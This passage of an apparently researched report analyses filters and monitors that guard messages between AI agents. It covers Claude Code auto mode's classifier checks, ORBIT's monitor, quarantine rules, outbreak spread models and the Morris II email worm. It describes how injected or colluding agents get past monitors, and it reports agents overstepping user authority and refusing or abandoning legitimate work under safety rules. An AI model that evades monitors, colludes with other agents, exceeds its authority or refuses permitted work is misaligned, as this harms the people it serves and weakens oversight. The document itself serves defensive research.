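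Larger teams benefited much less. MAPLE-Guard lowered damage only from 26.5% to 23.2% with 30 agents, and from 24.3% to 21.8% with 50. In tests without an attack, the task success rate changed by between −1.5 and +7.0 percentage points, so the guard did not noticeably disrupt these teams. But task success does not measure how many legitimate entries the gates quarantined.

### Claude Code's auto mode

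Claude Code can ask its user to approve commands and changes to files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests, and many stopped paying close attention. Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, leaves most of these decisions to classifiers. It blocks at some checkpoints and only warns at others.

| Checkpoint | Material inspected | Response to a flag |
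|---|---|---|
| Before the agent reads a tool's output | Files, web pages and other output | Adds a warning |
| Before a tool call runs | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Denies the call and gives a reason |
| Before an agent delegates to a subagent | The proposed delegation | Can deny the delegation |
| When a subagent returns its result | Everything the subagent did | Adds a warning to the result |

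The check on delegation exists because a subagent treats the orchestrator's instruction as if a user had written it. Suppose a user asks for a price comparison and the orchestrator tells a subagent to place an order. A classifier monitoring only the subagent would mistake the instruction for the user's request. During delegation, the classifier can still compare the instruction with what the user wrote.

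The check on return exists because a subagent given a legitimate task may still read a page that contains a prompt injection. The classifier reviews the subagent's actions before the result goes back. If it finds a problem, the orchestrator gets the result with a security warning in front of it.

Anthropic explains why each check exists, but not why the return check only warns. One likely reason is that denying a task before it starts loses almost no work, while discarding a result could waste an hour of good work because of one suspicious step. But with only a warning, the orchestrator still reads whatever the attacker has put into the result.

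The return check might not flag the freezer report, because the research agent only opened a supplier's page and wrote a report, and neither action is suspicious. The harm is in the account number, so a check based on actions has little evidence of it. The classifier that checks the orchestrator's tool calls might still deny the payment, because the user never named that account.

### Why the classifier ignores the agent's explanations

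The classifier for tool calls does not receive the agent's own text or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the agent's text so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user has already approved a deletion. Anthropic removes the tool output because most injections would enter there.

When Anthropic included the agent's text in the classifier's input, the classifier did worse on a test of overeager actions, in which an agent exceeds its authority while trying to help. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly requested, so Anthropic kept the users' messages. A filter for messages between agents cannot fully copy this design, because it has to inspect the agent's text.

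After a denial, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to do the task without working around the block. Anthropic expects a false block to require a single retry. After three denials in a row or 20 in one session, the agent stops and a person takes over, or the process ends if Claude Code is running without a user.

### Two stages and their error rates

The classifier for tool calls works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same material before deciding. Anthropic ran both stages on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

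| Data | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False-positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False-negative rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts at data theft | False-negative rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage automatically reviews what the first stage has stopped and can release it. It releases about 95% of the false alarms but also about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage catches. By the break-even formula for thresholds, this is worthwhile when one action in 1,000 is dangerous, as long as a miss does less harm than about 780 false blocks. When one in 100 is dangerous, the break-even point falls to about 77 false blocks.

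The 17% is a rough estimate because it represents only about nine of the 52 actions, and its 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

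All these figures are for tool calls. Neither this post nor Anthropic's longer August 2026 post gives error rates for the checks on delegation and return, so the figures do not show how well the system handles messages between agents.

### A stress test with ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. They wrote 128 prompts about four kinds of computer maintenance: deleting branches of code, cancelling jobs on a cluster, restarting services and removing stored files. The prompts varied in how specific they were, how many targets they could cover and how much damage a mistake would do. For example, a request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" authorised cancelling some jobs but not similar ones for other tickets or owners.

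Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the requests in isolated test environments and attempted 253 actions that would change something. Claude Opus compared each action with a fixed list of permitted targets. A person checked 50 of Claude Opus's labels and agreed with 44.

| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | False-negative rate | Safe actions blocked | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 | 81.0% | 22 of 111 | 19.8% |
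| The 160 that reached the classifier | 64 of 91 | 70.3% | 22 of 69 | 31.9% |
| The 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 | 100% | 0 of 42 | 0% |

Auto mode lets agents edit files inside the project folder without a check by the classifier, because users can review and undo those edits. In the test, some of these files controlled jobs and stored data. When the agent could not find the usual command for removing something, it often edited the file instead. These edits made up 36.8% of all actions and 44% of the misses. The other 56% of misses were the classifier's own errors, which would have remained even if it had checked every edit.

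The classifier was stricter when a mistake could do more damage, but not much more accurate. Between low-risk and high-risk settings, its overall false-negative rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while its false-positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Across all prompts, the agent safely completed 32.8% of tasks with auto mode and 29.7% without any permission checks.

Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% error rate does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together, whereas Anthropic used examples from its employees' ordinary work. The share of actions that skipped the classifier also depends on the test's design, since many real project folders do not contain files that control live systems. But the results show that an error rate measured on everyday traffic can greatly understate the rate for vague requests.

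### Changes since the launch

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, a code editor. Anthropic says subagents inherit auto mode from the agent that starts them.

Anthropic has added rules that the classifier cannot override. The classifier should now never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks for it. Organisations can add their own prohibitions, and users' fixed rules for denying an action or asking a person apply before the classifier runs. The classifier also receives more information about the project. For instance, it checks whether a destination is public or private before an agent uploads code there.

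To test these changes, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's false-negative rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo had shared with Anthropic and a second set it had withheld. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Neither figure is directly comparable with the earlier 17%, because the actions were different.

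*Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study of approval systems for coding agents, reports that permitted file operations inside the working folder still skip the classifier in Claude Code 2.1.288, the version it used.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier itself stopped the attacks, however, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the company's latest models even without permission checks. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that a security researcher published a working attack on Claude Code in auto mode on 26 August 2026.

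## What blocking costs the work

The earlier calculations used a single figure of €30 for each false hold. That figure combines several costs but omits others that the firm incurs on every message, flagged or not.

### Six kinds of cost

| Cost | When the freezer firm pays it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | On every inspected message | The orchestrator waits for a verdict before it can read the report |
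| Computation | On every inspected message | The firm pays to run the judge |
| Reviewers' time | On every flagged message | An employee calls the supplier to check the account |
| Lost information | When the filter removes legitimate content | The orchestrator never learns the delivery time |
| Repeated attempts | When the sender tries again | The research agent searches again and writes a second report |
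| Failed tasks | When no attempt succeeds in time | The supplier's offer expires |

Delay can do disproportionate damage when agents work within a time limit. Hagag and colleagues tested their monitor on agents that divide software jobs among themselves under such a limit. Waiting for the judge took so much of the available time that the agents got only about 40% of their turns, and they left those runs out of their results. Computation was cheap by comparison. A batch of 50 coding tasks with the monitor cost $40.76 on average, or about 82 cents a task, including the agents' own model calls.

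Delay and computation don't affect the choice of threshold, because the filter has to score each message whatever the threshold is. But they affect whether the filter is worth running. Suppose one message in 1,000 is an attack and the freezer firm uses Qwen3 at its original thresholds. Per message, the filter prevents about €1.17 in expected losses and causes about €0.66 in losses from false holds, so it saves about €0.51. If delay and computation cost more than that, the firm is better off without the filter.

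The time reviewers spend grows with the number of flags. At the company that sends 10,000 messages a day, Gemma would flag 1,055 of them. Reviewing those at two minutes each would take about 35 hours a day, the work of more than four full-time reviewers.

The effect of lost information is harder to measure because it depends on what the recipient needed. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for privacy leaks within teams of agents, includes an extreme case. In 50 scenarios, a strict rule prevented agents from sharing any sensitive data with one another, and task success fell to between 35% and 65%. The paper recommends letting through only the fields a task requires.

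### ORBIT's test with a team of programmers

Hagag and colleagues measured security and lost work on the same set of tasks, which few other tests do. In their ORBIT framework, several GPT-5.4 agents work in one code repository at the same time, each assigned a different known bug to fix. Each condition had 50 tasks.

In one attack, a compromised agent is told to fix its own bug properly, as cover, and to introduce a security flaw. For example, it might add a "health check" that passes a user's text straight to the command line. In the collusion test, two agents make individually harmless changes that together create a flaw. One agent moves the code that opens files into a new function, omits the safety check on file names, and leaves a comment that the caller checks them. The other agent calls the function without checking the names.

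The monitor uses GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to judge each message or tool call without the earlier conversation. The model returns a score from 0 (clearly benign) to 1 (clearly malicious) with a short reason, and the monitor blocks anything that scores 0.5 or more.

| | No defence | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, compromised agent | 72% | 12% |
| Attack success, collusion | 30% | 30% |
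| Bugs fixed, no attack | 55.5% | 52.0% |
| Harmless tasks with at least one false block | 0% | 28% |

The monitor cut the compromised agent's success rate by 60 percentage points (95% confidence interval 46 to 74). It made no measurable difference to collusion, where it found almost nothing to block. A second defence, the guardian, gave the judge the full history of the agent it was checking. The guardian also reduced the compromised agent's success rate to 12%, but colluding agents succeeded in 34% of tasks, because one agent's history doesn't help much if the other half of the flaw is in another agent's work.

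The monitor made 27 false blocks, which affected 14 of the 50 harmless tasks. If the blocks had fallen at random, they would have affected about 21 tasks, so they were clustered, as they were in Liu's AgentDojo results.

Hagag and colleagues found no statistically clear loss of work. The share of bugs fixed fell by 3.5 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 9.0 to a gain of 2.0, so the result is compatible with either no loss or a fairly serious one. If the whole drop came from the 14 tasks with a false block, the share fixed in those tasks fell by 12.5 points on average.

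### Raising ORBIT's threshold

Hagag and colleagues also tested the monitor at thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9.

| Threshold | Attack success, compromised agent | False blocks in 50 harmless tasks | Change in bugs fixed, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 72% | 0 | – |
| 0.5 | 12% | 27 | −3.5 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 10 | +2.5 |
| 0.9 | 30% | 3 | +4.0 |

At a threshold of 0.9, the monitor wrongly blocked only three messages, but the attack success rate rose back to 30%. The apparent gains in bugs fixed are probably noise, since it is not obvious how blocking almost nothing would help programmers fix more bugs.

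The same break-even reasoning applies to whole tasks. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 such tasks and an attacker has compromised an agent in 10 of them. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 would prevent 1.8 successful attacks and cause about 475 more false blocks. The lower threshold is worth using if a successful attack does more harm than about 264 false blocks. A hidden security flaw in a company's software could easily do that much harm, particularly if an agent recovers from most false blocks by itself.

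### How much of this applies to messages

Most of the monitor's benefit against compromised agents probably came from checking tool calls, although the results don't separate tool calls from messages. The compromised agent is instructed never to mention its second task in a message, so the flaw appears in its code edits. A filter that inspected only messages might have stopped far fewer of these attacks. The count of 27 false blocks also combines tool calls and messages, so it doesn't give a false-positive rate for messages alone.

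The judge may have had information that a real filter would lack. ORBIT can give the judge the type of attack to look for, and its list of warning signs has an entry for compromised agents but none for collusion. If the coding tests used that list, this would have helped the monitor in the test where it did well. Hagag and colleagues also wrote the attacks from fixed templates and did not adapt them to the monitor, which they say probably makes the defences look better than they are.

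On other tasks, the monitor may have stopped agents from finishing some legitimate work. Agents running on Qwen3-235B completed 49 of 52 harmless browser tasks (94.2%) without a defence and 44 (84.6%) with the monitor. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. With GPT-5.4, the monitor caused no apparent loss on these tasks.

### Summarising instead of blocking

In the coding test, only ORBIT's dual-LLM defence clearly harmed the work, and it never blocks anything. A second model, which has no tools, reads the tools' output and writes a summary. The agent that holds the tools works from that summary instead of reading the output directly.

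The defence lowered the share of bugs fixed by 9.2 points (confidence interval 4.5 to 14.0). In the second model call, the model must write a few sentences and a short list of facts, without long quotations. That may be enough for a web page, but a programmer often needs the exact code or error message. The defence also protected less well than the monitor against a compromised agent, whose attack success rate fell only to 48%.

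Summarising affects every tool result, even when no one is attacking, while a monitor affects only what it blocks. The agent also may not know what a summary left out, so it has no reason to ask for it. After a block, it can at least try something else.

### The argument that false blocks are cheap

Hagag and colleagues say the monitor does little to hinder the agent's work because it blocks one action at a time, and the agent can then look for another way to do the same job. If this holds generally, operators can set low risk thresholds and tolerate many false blocks.

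For a filter between agents, the argument holds only if the sender learns that the filter blocked its message, there is another permitted way to do the job, retrying doesn't help attackers too much, and someone can replace whatever the recipient lost.

### Telling the sender

ORBIT's monitor notifies an agent when it blocks a tool call, but it removes blocked messages from the conversation without notifying the sender. A research agent whose report was removed might assume that the orchestrator had received it and wait for a reply. The evidence that agents recover by retrying may therefore apply mainly to tool calls.

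An explanation seems to help more than a bare refusal. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, tested a guard that checks tool calls against formal rules, such as a rule that an order must belong to the customer who wants to change it. It doesn't use a risk score. Five Qwen models worked on customer-service tasks under three conditions:

| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No guard | 72.7% |
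| Guard says only that the call did not run | 68.9% |
| Guard also gives the broken rule and a hint | 70.9% |

With the explanation, agents later carried out 48 blocked actions, up from 34 after a bare refusal, and they repeated blocked calls less often. These recoveries were a small share of the 1,702 calls that the guard stopped in the two conditions, though many of those calls should have stayed blocked. The explanation improved results for four of the five models, but the largest model completed 71.2% of tasks with it, compared with 75.9% after a bare refusal. Each task ran only once per condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

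### Finding another way

Programmers can usually write the same fix in several ways, which probably explains why ORBIT's agents recovered so well. Other jobs allow fewer alternatives. If a filter holds every report with a new account number, the research agent can't solve the problem by rewording the report, because the orchestrator needs the number to pay.

In a second set of tests by Sankar and colleagues, the agents could read a customer's records but not change anything. Many of the harmless tasks required a change, and the agents had no permitted alternative. The guard cut the success rate of direct prompt injections from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, even though the guard explained its refusals. Success stayed the same in the telecom tasks, which required no changes.

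*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found a close link between false alarms and failed tasks. Embodied agents act in physical or simulated surroundings, for example by controlling a robot. The table shows how often an agent completed safe tasks while EMBGuard, one of the guardrails in the study, checked its plans.

| Set-up | False-positive rate | Safe tasks completed | Fall relative to no guardrail |
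|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | – | 61.9% | – |
| EMBGuard, text only | 26.8% | 45.2% | 27% |
| EMBGuard, text and camera image | 18.1% | 50.7% | 18% |

The relative fall in completed tasks almost equals the false-positive rate, as expected if nearly every false block ended a task the agent would otherwise have completed. These agents worked alone, but a team would face the same problem if its software ended a task after the first block.

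Operators often limit retries after a block, so an agent may fail a task that it could have completed another way. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, the guard explains each block and the agent proposes a different action. If the guard approves none of the proposals within a fixed number of attempts, the run ends and counts as a failure.

Agents sometimes give up without reaching a limit. *AgentGuard* (2026) added 15 safety rules to the instructions of Claude Code and tested it on tasks that contained a planted problem. Human reviewers found that the agent refused, skipped or abandoned legitimate work that was safe and still possible in 58 of 300 runs (19.3%). They found no such runs without the rules. The rules are instructions, not a filter, but the result suggests that an agent may not carry on with the rest of its job after one part is stopped. The average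 run cost only 2.5% more and took 3.9% longer, so an operator who measured only money and time would have missed most of the loss.

### Retries by an attacker

A compromised agent can also reword its message and try again. Suppose the filter classifies each new wording independently and has Gemma's rates, flagging 83.8% of attacks and 11.4% of legitimate messages. The table shows what happens if senders can retry up to a limit.

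| Attempts allowed | Legitimate messages that never get through | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4% | 16.2% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 29.8% |
| 3 | 0.15% | 41.2% |
| 5 | 0.002% | 58.7% |

The second attempt rescues most of the legitimate messages, and later attempts mainly help attackers. Whether even one retry is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed attack does compared with a false hold. If 2% of messages are attacks, a second attempt rescues about 36 legitimate messages for each extra attack that gets through. For the freezer firm, where a missed attack does as much harm as 90 false holds, the retry would do more harm than it prevented. The firm would do better to send a held report about payments straight to a person.

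The verdicts on two versions of one message are rarely independent, so a second attempt will help both honest senders and attackers less than the table suggests. In ORBIT, the monitor intervened repeatedly against compromised agents, and they succeeded in only 12% of tasks, but their instructions were not adapted to the monitor.

Repeated blocks are also evidence about the sender. At Gemma's rates, a filter is about 7.4 times as likely to flag an attack as a legitimate message. If the chance of an attack starts at 2%, one flag raises it to 13% and three consecutive flags raise it to 89%, again assuming independent verdicts. This supports limits such as Claude Code's, which stops the agent after three denials in a row. But false alarms tend to cluster in certain kinds of work, so an honest agent that handles security reports could reach such a limit quickly.

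### A text filter that removed the evidence

Some messages contain information that no other agent has. Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, tested a filter on 65 questions. The evidence for each question is divided among about four specialist agents, and a coordinator has to combine their contributions to find the answer.

Each specialist sends the coordinator a short written claim and its KV cache, a large block of numbers that a language model stores while it processes text. The cache can carry much more detail than the claim. In the attack, one specialist per question had instructions to argue for a wrong answer. The filter read only the written claims, but when it rejected a claim, it also removed that specialist's cache.

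| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions from compromised specialists | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Contributions from honest specialists | 89 | 99 | 188 |

The filter caught 51% of the bad contributions and rejected 47% of the honest ones, so it did little better than rejecting half of all contributions at random. The coordinator's accuracy on the questions fell from 23.1% to 20.0%.

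That fall is only two questions, from 15 correct answers to 13, so it may be chance. When nobody was attacking, the filter also reduced correct answers from 22 to 20. It increased the estimated time per question from 2.4 to 4.5 seconds and more than doubled the amount of text the models processed.

The filter removed an average of 1.4 honest specialists per question, and this set-up gave them no second attempt. In a separate test without an attacker, Brito and Baquero took 21 questions that the coordinator had answered correctly and removed one specialist at a time. For 10 of the questions, at least one of these removals made the answer wrong. The other specialists did not have the missing evidence, so a retry could help only if the filter accepted the second version of the blocked message.

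The experiment shows that false blocks can do substantial harm, but it doesn't show that a better filter would also lower accuracy. Even this filter helped when a missed attack did enough damage. In two other attacks, the compromised specialist corrupted its cache while its written claim looked plausible. Without a defence, the coordinator got every question wrong. With the text filter, it answered 15.4% and 13.8% of them correctly, presumably because the filter happened to remove some of the corrupted caches along with the claims.

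### A quarantine rule without false rejections

Brito and Baquero also tested a much narrower rule, which doesn't use the text and instead measures the size of the numbers in each specialist's cache. It compares each specialist's value with the median for the other specialists on the same question. If the ratio is above 1.25, the rule quarantines that cache, but never removes more than one specialist per question.

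The rule caught the corrupted cache on all 65 questions in both attacks. It rejected no honest specialist during the attacks and none of the 253 contributions in runs without an attacker. Accuracy rose from zero to 33.8% in one attack and 38.5% in the other. On a larger set of 7,405 questions, the rule again caught every corrupted cache and made no false rejections.

The rule worked so well because these attacks made the numbers in the cache abnormally large. One attack replaced part of the cache with random values, and the other multiplied part of it by eight. Honest specialists had different evidence and wrote different claims, but the numbers in their caches were of similar size. An unusual claim therefore wouldn't cause the rule to reject an honest specialist, though it might cause a text filter to do so.

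The rule applies only in a narrow setting. Brito and Baquero chose the threshold after the attacks, and they did not test the rule on the specialists that argued for a wrong answer. The rule missed every attack that kept the numbers at a normal size. It also assumes that only one specialist is compromised. If two are compromised, removing one leaves many attacks in place, and removing both discards about half the evidence. Most teams of agents exchange only text, so they have no caches to measure.

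A firm can still use the same idea by checking a specific fact instead of judging how suspicious a message sounds. The freezer firm could hold a report only if its account number differs from the one in the supplier's file. This rule would let through harmless reports that mention deposits or urgent deadlines. It would still hold reports of genuine account changes, and it wouldn't work for a new supplier with no account number on file.

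### Security and cooperation

A defence can also slow a team by making the agents less willing to help one another. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, using a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. An attacker sent one agent a message designed to make the team mix chemicals that would explode, and the agents could pass the instruction on to one another.

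Peigné and colleagues tested safety instructions and planted memories, which they called vaccines, rather than filters. A planted memory is a false record of an agent safely handling a malicious request, placed at the start of that agent's history. Each defence had a passive version, which only encouraged the agent to refuse, and an active version, which also encouraged it to stop the attack from spreading.

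Cooperation was measured by giving agents harmless but unusual requests and counting how many they accepted. The table gives averages across five OpenAI models.

| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless unusual requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive memories | 83.3% | 87.5% |
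| Active memories | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions made the laboratory safer, but they also made agents reject many harmless requests. One version of GPT-4o accepted 91.7% of the unusual but harmless requests without a defence and only 16.7% with active instructions. The planted memories had almost no effect on cooperation, and the active memories gave the best protection on average. The "tax" in the paper's title, meaning the loss of cooperation, therefore depends heavily on the defence.

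These models are now old, and Peigné and colleagues note that accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of how well agents work together. They also say they did not test defences that use classifiers to check each message. Holding a message back doesn't have to change how the recipient treats the messages that do arrive, but attaching warnings might, because a warning works by making the recipient more suspicious. An operator could check for this by sending the team harmless but unusual requests with the warnings on and off, and comparing how many the agents carry out.

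## Attacks that get past a message filter

A filter that scores one message at a time can stop an attack only if at least one message looks suspicious by itself. Suppose an attacker controls both the research agent and the invoice-checking agent at the freezer firm. The research agent tells the orchestrator that the supplier has changed banks, and later that no other supplier can deliver this month. The invoice agent reports that it has checked the new account. Together, these messages persuade the orchestrator to pay the attacker. Honest agents could send all three on an ordinary day, so a filter is unlikely to hold any of them.

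### Harm that no single message contains

*When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) studies attacks whose pieces become harmful only when a team combines them. According to the paper, a monitor that checks one piece at a time fails if each piece looks harmless and the pieces are statistically indistinguishable from legitimate traffic. If the pieces look harmless but are statistically unusual, a check for unusual traffic may still catch one of them.

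Tests that label messages one at a time can miss this problem. A tester might reasonably label all three messages in the example as legitimate, so the filter would get a perfect score for delivering them even though the firm would lose its deposit.

Checking every combination of messages is impractical. A task with 200 messages contains 19,900 pairs, and a laptop would need more than two days to check them all at Gemma's average of 9.47 seconds per verdict. A monitor can instead follow one running record of the whole team. In *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the monitor receives every agent's reasoning, actions and observations as they happen, and can stop the run before another program combines the pieces of the attack. This works only if a trusted layer controls what happens after the run. For example, a payment service could hold each transfer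 until the monitor has finished.

Persuasion is hard to filter because it doesn't have to contain an instruction. The claim that no other supplier can deliver this month is a reason to act, and the research agent's job is to provide such reasons. A filter that held every persuasive message would also hold much of the team's useful work.

A judge also cannot tell from the text whether the invoice agent checked the account. *MESA* (2026) measures what false claims do once they enter a team. It intercepts one communication channel at a time, replaces the messages with relevant but incorrect information, and lets the agents continue. Later agents may ignore the error, change it or amplify it. An operator could use such a test to find the channels where false information does the most harm, and add independent checks there.

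Collusion between agents may give a message filter almost nothing to score. If the attacker instructed both agents beforehand, the only sign may be that one confirms what the other reported, which honest agents also do. In ORBIT, colluding agents succeeded as often with the message monitor as without it.

### How a message spreads

An attack can do much more damage if each agent that accepts a message passes it on. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, gives a formula for the average number of new agents that one infected agent goes on to infect. For a team of similar agents, it is

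R = λ × τ × d × s × p

Here λ (lambda) is the number of contacts an infected agent makes per hour, and τ (tau, not the earlier threshold multiplier) is the number of hours it stays active. The other three terms are probabilities: d that a message is delivered, s that the recipient follows it, and p that the infection persists in the recipient, for example in its memory.

Suppose an infected agent contacts ten others an hour for two hours. Without a filter, every message arrives. Half of the recipients follow the message, and the infection persists in 30% of those that do. R is then 10 × 2 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 3.

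Quarantine lowers d. If a filter with recall r inspects every message, it delivers 1 − r of the attacks, so the average falls to R × (1 − r). The table applies this formula to the two judges that Gosmar and Dahl tested, at their original thresholds.

| Filter | Recall | New infections per infected agent | New infections at the fifth hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3 | 243 |
| Qwen3 | 0.434 | 1.7 | 14 |
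| Gemma | 0.838 | 0.49 | 0.03 |

If each infected agent infects fewer than one other on average, each round of infections is smaller than the last on average, and the outbreak dies out. With Gemma, an outbreak would reach about two agents in total, including the first. With Qwen3, it could keep growing until no agents were left to infect. To bring the average down to one, a filter needs a recall of 1 − 1/R, where R is the average without the filter. If R is 3, the required recall is about 67%.

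A weak filter can still contain an outbreak if the operator also removes infected agents quickly. Halving the time each infected agent stays active would reduce the figure for Qwen3 from 1.7 to 0.85. But even an outbreak that dies out can be expensive if the first infected agent is the one that makes payments.

Shared boards make containment harder because one post can reach the whole team. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) calculates R as the number of agents that read each message times the probability that a reader follows it and passes it on. On a forum where every agent reads every post, R would exceed one for even the most resistant model in the paper's comparison if there were more than ten agents. If R is 3 on a board with ten readers, it would be 9 on a board with thirty, and the recall a filter needs for containment would rise from 67% to 89%.

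The same arithmetic suggests using a slow but accurate judge on the most widely shared items first. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found that a few widely shared files and other items accounted for much of the spread, so screening them first could provide substantial protection with less work than screening everything.

### Two groups that infect each other

A single average can hide an outbreak that moves back and forth between groups of agents. Matsuoka's invented example has networked agents, which can write to shared memory, and more isolated agents, which read some of their output.

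| Infected agent | New infections among networked agents | New infections among isolated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Networked | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Isolated | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Neither group could sustain an outbreak alone, because an infected agent infects fewer than one other agent in its own group on average. But each group also infects the other. The overall growth factor is the largest eigenvalue of this table, 1.092, so the outbreak grows by about 9% a round once the mix of infected agents settles.

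When both within-group figures are below one, the outbreak grows only if the product of the two cross-group figures is greater than the product of the amounts by which the two within-group figures fall short of one. In the example, the first product is 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22 and the second is (1 − 0.75) × (1 − 0.45), or about 0.14, so the condition is met.

An operator might therefore contain the outbreak by filtering only messages between the two groups. With Qwen3's recall, filtering messages from networked to isolated agents would reduce the value for that direction from 0.40 to about 0.23. This would lower the cross-group product to 0.125, just below the limit of 0.1375. Matsuoka's controls, which include isolating messages and removing infected agents faster, reduce the growth factor to 0.381, but those values are also invented.

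### When every copy gets the same score

The formula R × (1 − r) assumes that the filter catches or misses each copy of a message independently. But Gemma's recall of 83.8% is an average over 500 different attacks, not the chance of flagging any particular one. A deterministic filter gives identical copies the same score, so a message that passes once can pass at every hop.

The table shows the average number of new infections at each hop under the two assumptions. Both cases start with one infected agent in a very large team and use an R of 3 and Gemma's recall.

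| Hop | Each copy judged independently | Every copy gets the same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 39 |

Average recall can greatly overstate how well a filter contains an outbreak. The figures match at the first hop, so a one-hop test cannot show the difference. At later hops, the last column averages two outcomes. The filter stops every copy of 83.8% of attacks, which ends those outbreaks immediately. It has no effect on the other 16.2%, which cause an average of 243 new infections at the fifth hop.

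Matsuoka acknowledges that the model assumes infected agents act independently, an assumption that real fleets violate through shared models and credentials, among other things. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly warns that shared prompts and model versions can cause failures to cluster. It recommends estimating the rate of spread for each deployment instead of inferring it from a single-step test. Both warnings are about the agents, but a filter used throughout a team is also a shared component.

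Real messages probably fall between the two extremes. Agents may reword what they pass on, and a judge that also reads the surrounding conversation receives different input at each hop. These differences make the verdicts at each hop somewhat more independent, but only if they are large enough to change a verdict.

Using different detectors at different points in the team can also help. If Gemma's and Qwen3's errors were unrelated, only about 9% of attacks would get past both. But detectors often miss the same attacks, and Gosmar and Dahl's text rules caught nothing that Gemma had missed.

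Updating the filter after the first detection may be the most useful remedy, because once a person or another detector identifies the message, the operator can block every identical copy. If R is 3 and the filter misses the message, an update after the second hop would leave about 13 infected agents, compared with 121 after the fourth. The operator would still have to remove copies already saved in the agents' memories.

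*Phagocytes* (2011) describes a similar defence against older computer worms, in which guard computers watched for connected machines that behaved alike. When a guard detected a worm, it cut the links to the infected area and alerted neighbouring guards. A guard that received alerts from more than half its neighbours passed the warning on to the rest. Agents could share warnings in the same way, although false alarms would spread too.

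### The Morris II detector

An early detector for self-replicating messages worked by detecting the copying. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built Morris II, a worm that spreads between AI email assistants and is named after the Morris worm of 1988. The assistants store incoming email and retrieve some of it when they write new messages. A hostile email can therefore enter an assistant's input and cause the assistant to copy it into a reply, which carries it to another assistant's store.

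In a test over 20 hops, the worm kept copying itself and carrying out its task almost every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the worm's success rate fell to 64% by the last hop. The Claude result suggests that copies can stay similar for many hops, which is when a filter is most likely to repeat its errors.

The Virtual Donkey detector compares each email an assistant writes with the emails in the assistant's input. It uses three standard measures of how much two texts overlap and keeps the highest value of each. A small classifier turns those values into a score. If the score is too high, the program warns the user, who decides whether to send the email. The detector needs no extra call to a language model, so it adds little delay.

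Cohen and colleagues trained the detector on 70% of a set of 10,000 emails and tested it on the other 30%. The emails came from the Enron collection, a public archive of a failed energy company's correspondence. Half were from runs with a worm, all using the same hostile prompt. They then tested the trained detector on new tasks for the worm, 20 other prompts for overriding an assistant's instructions, and a collection of Hillary Clinton's emails. Each new test had 3,000 emails, half of them from worm runs.

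| Test | Recall at a threshold of 0.5 | False-positive rate at 0.5 | False-positive rate when every worm is caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Worm that changes the writing style | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Worm that adds a phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| Worm that adds advertising | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| Different override prompts | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
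| Clinton emails | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

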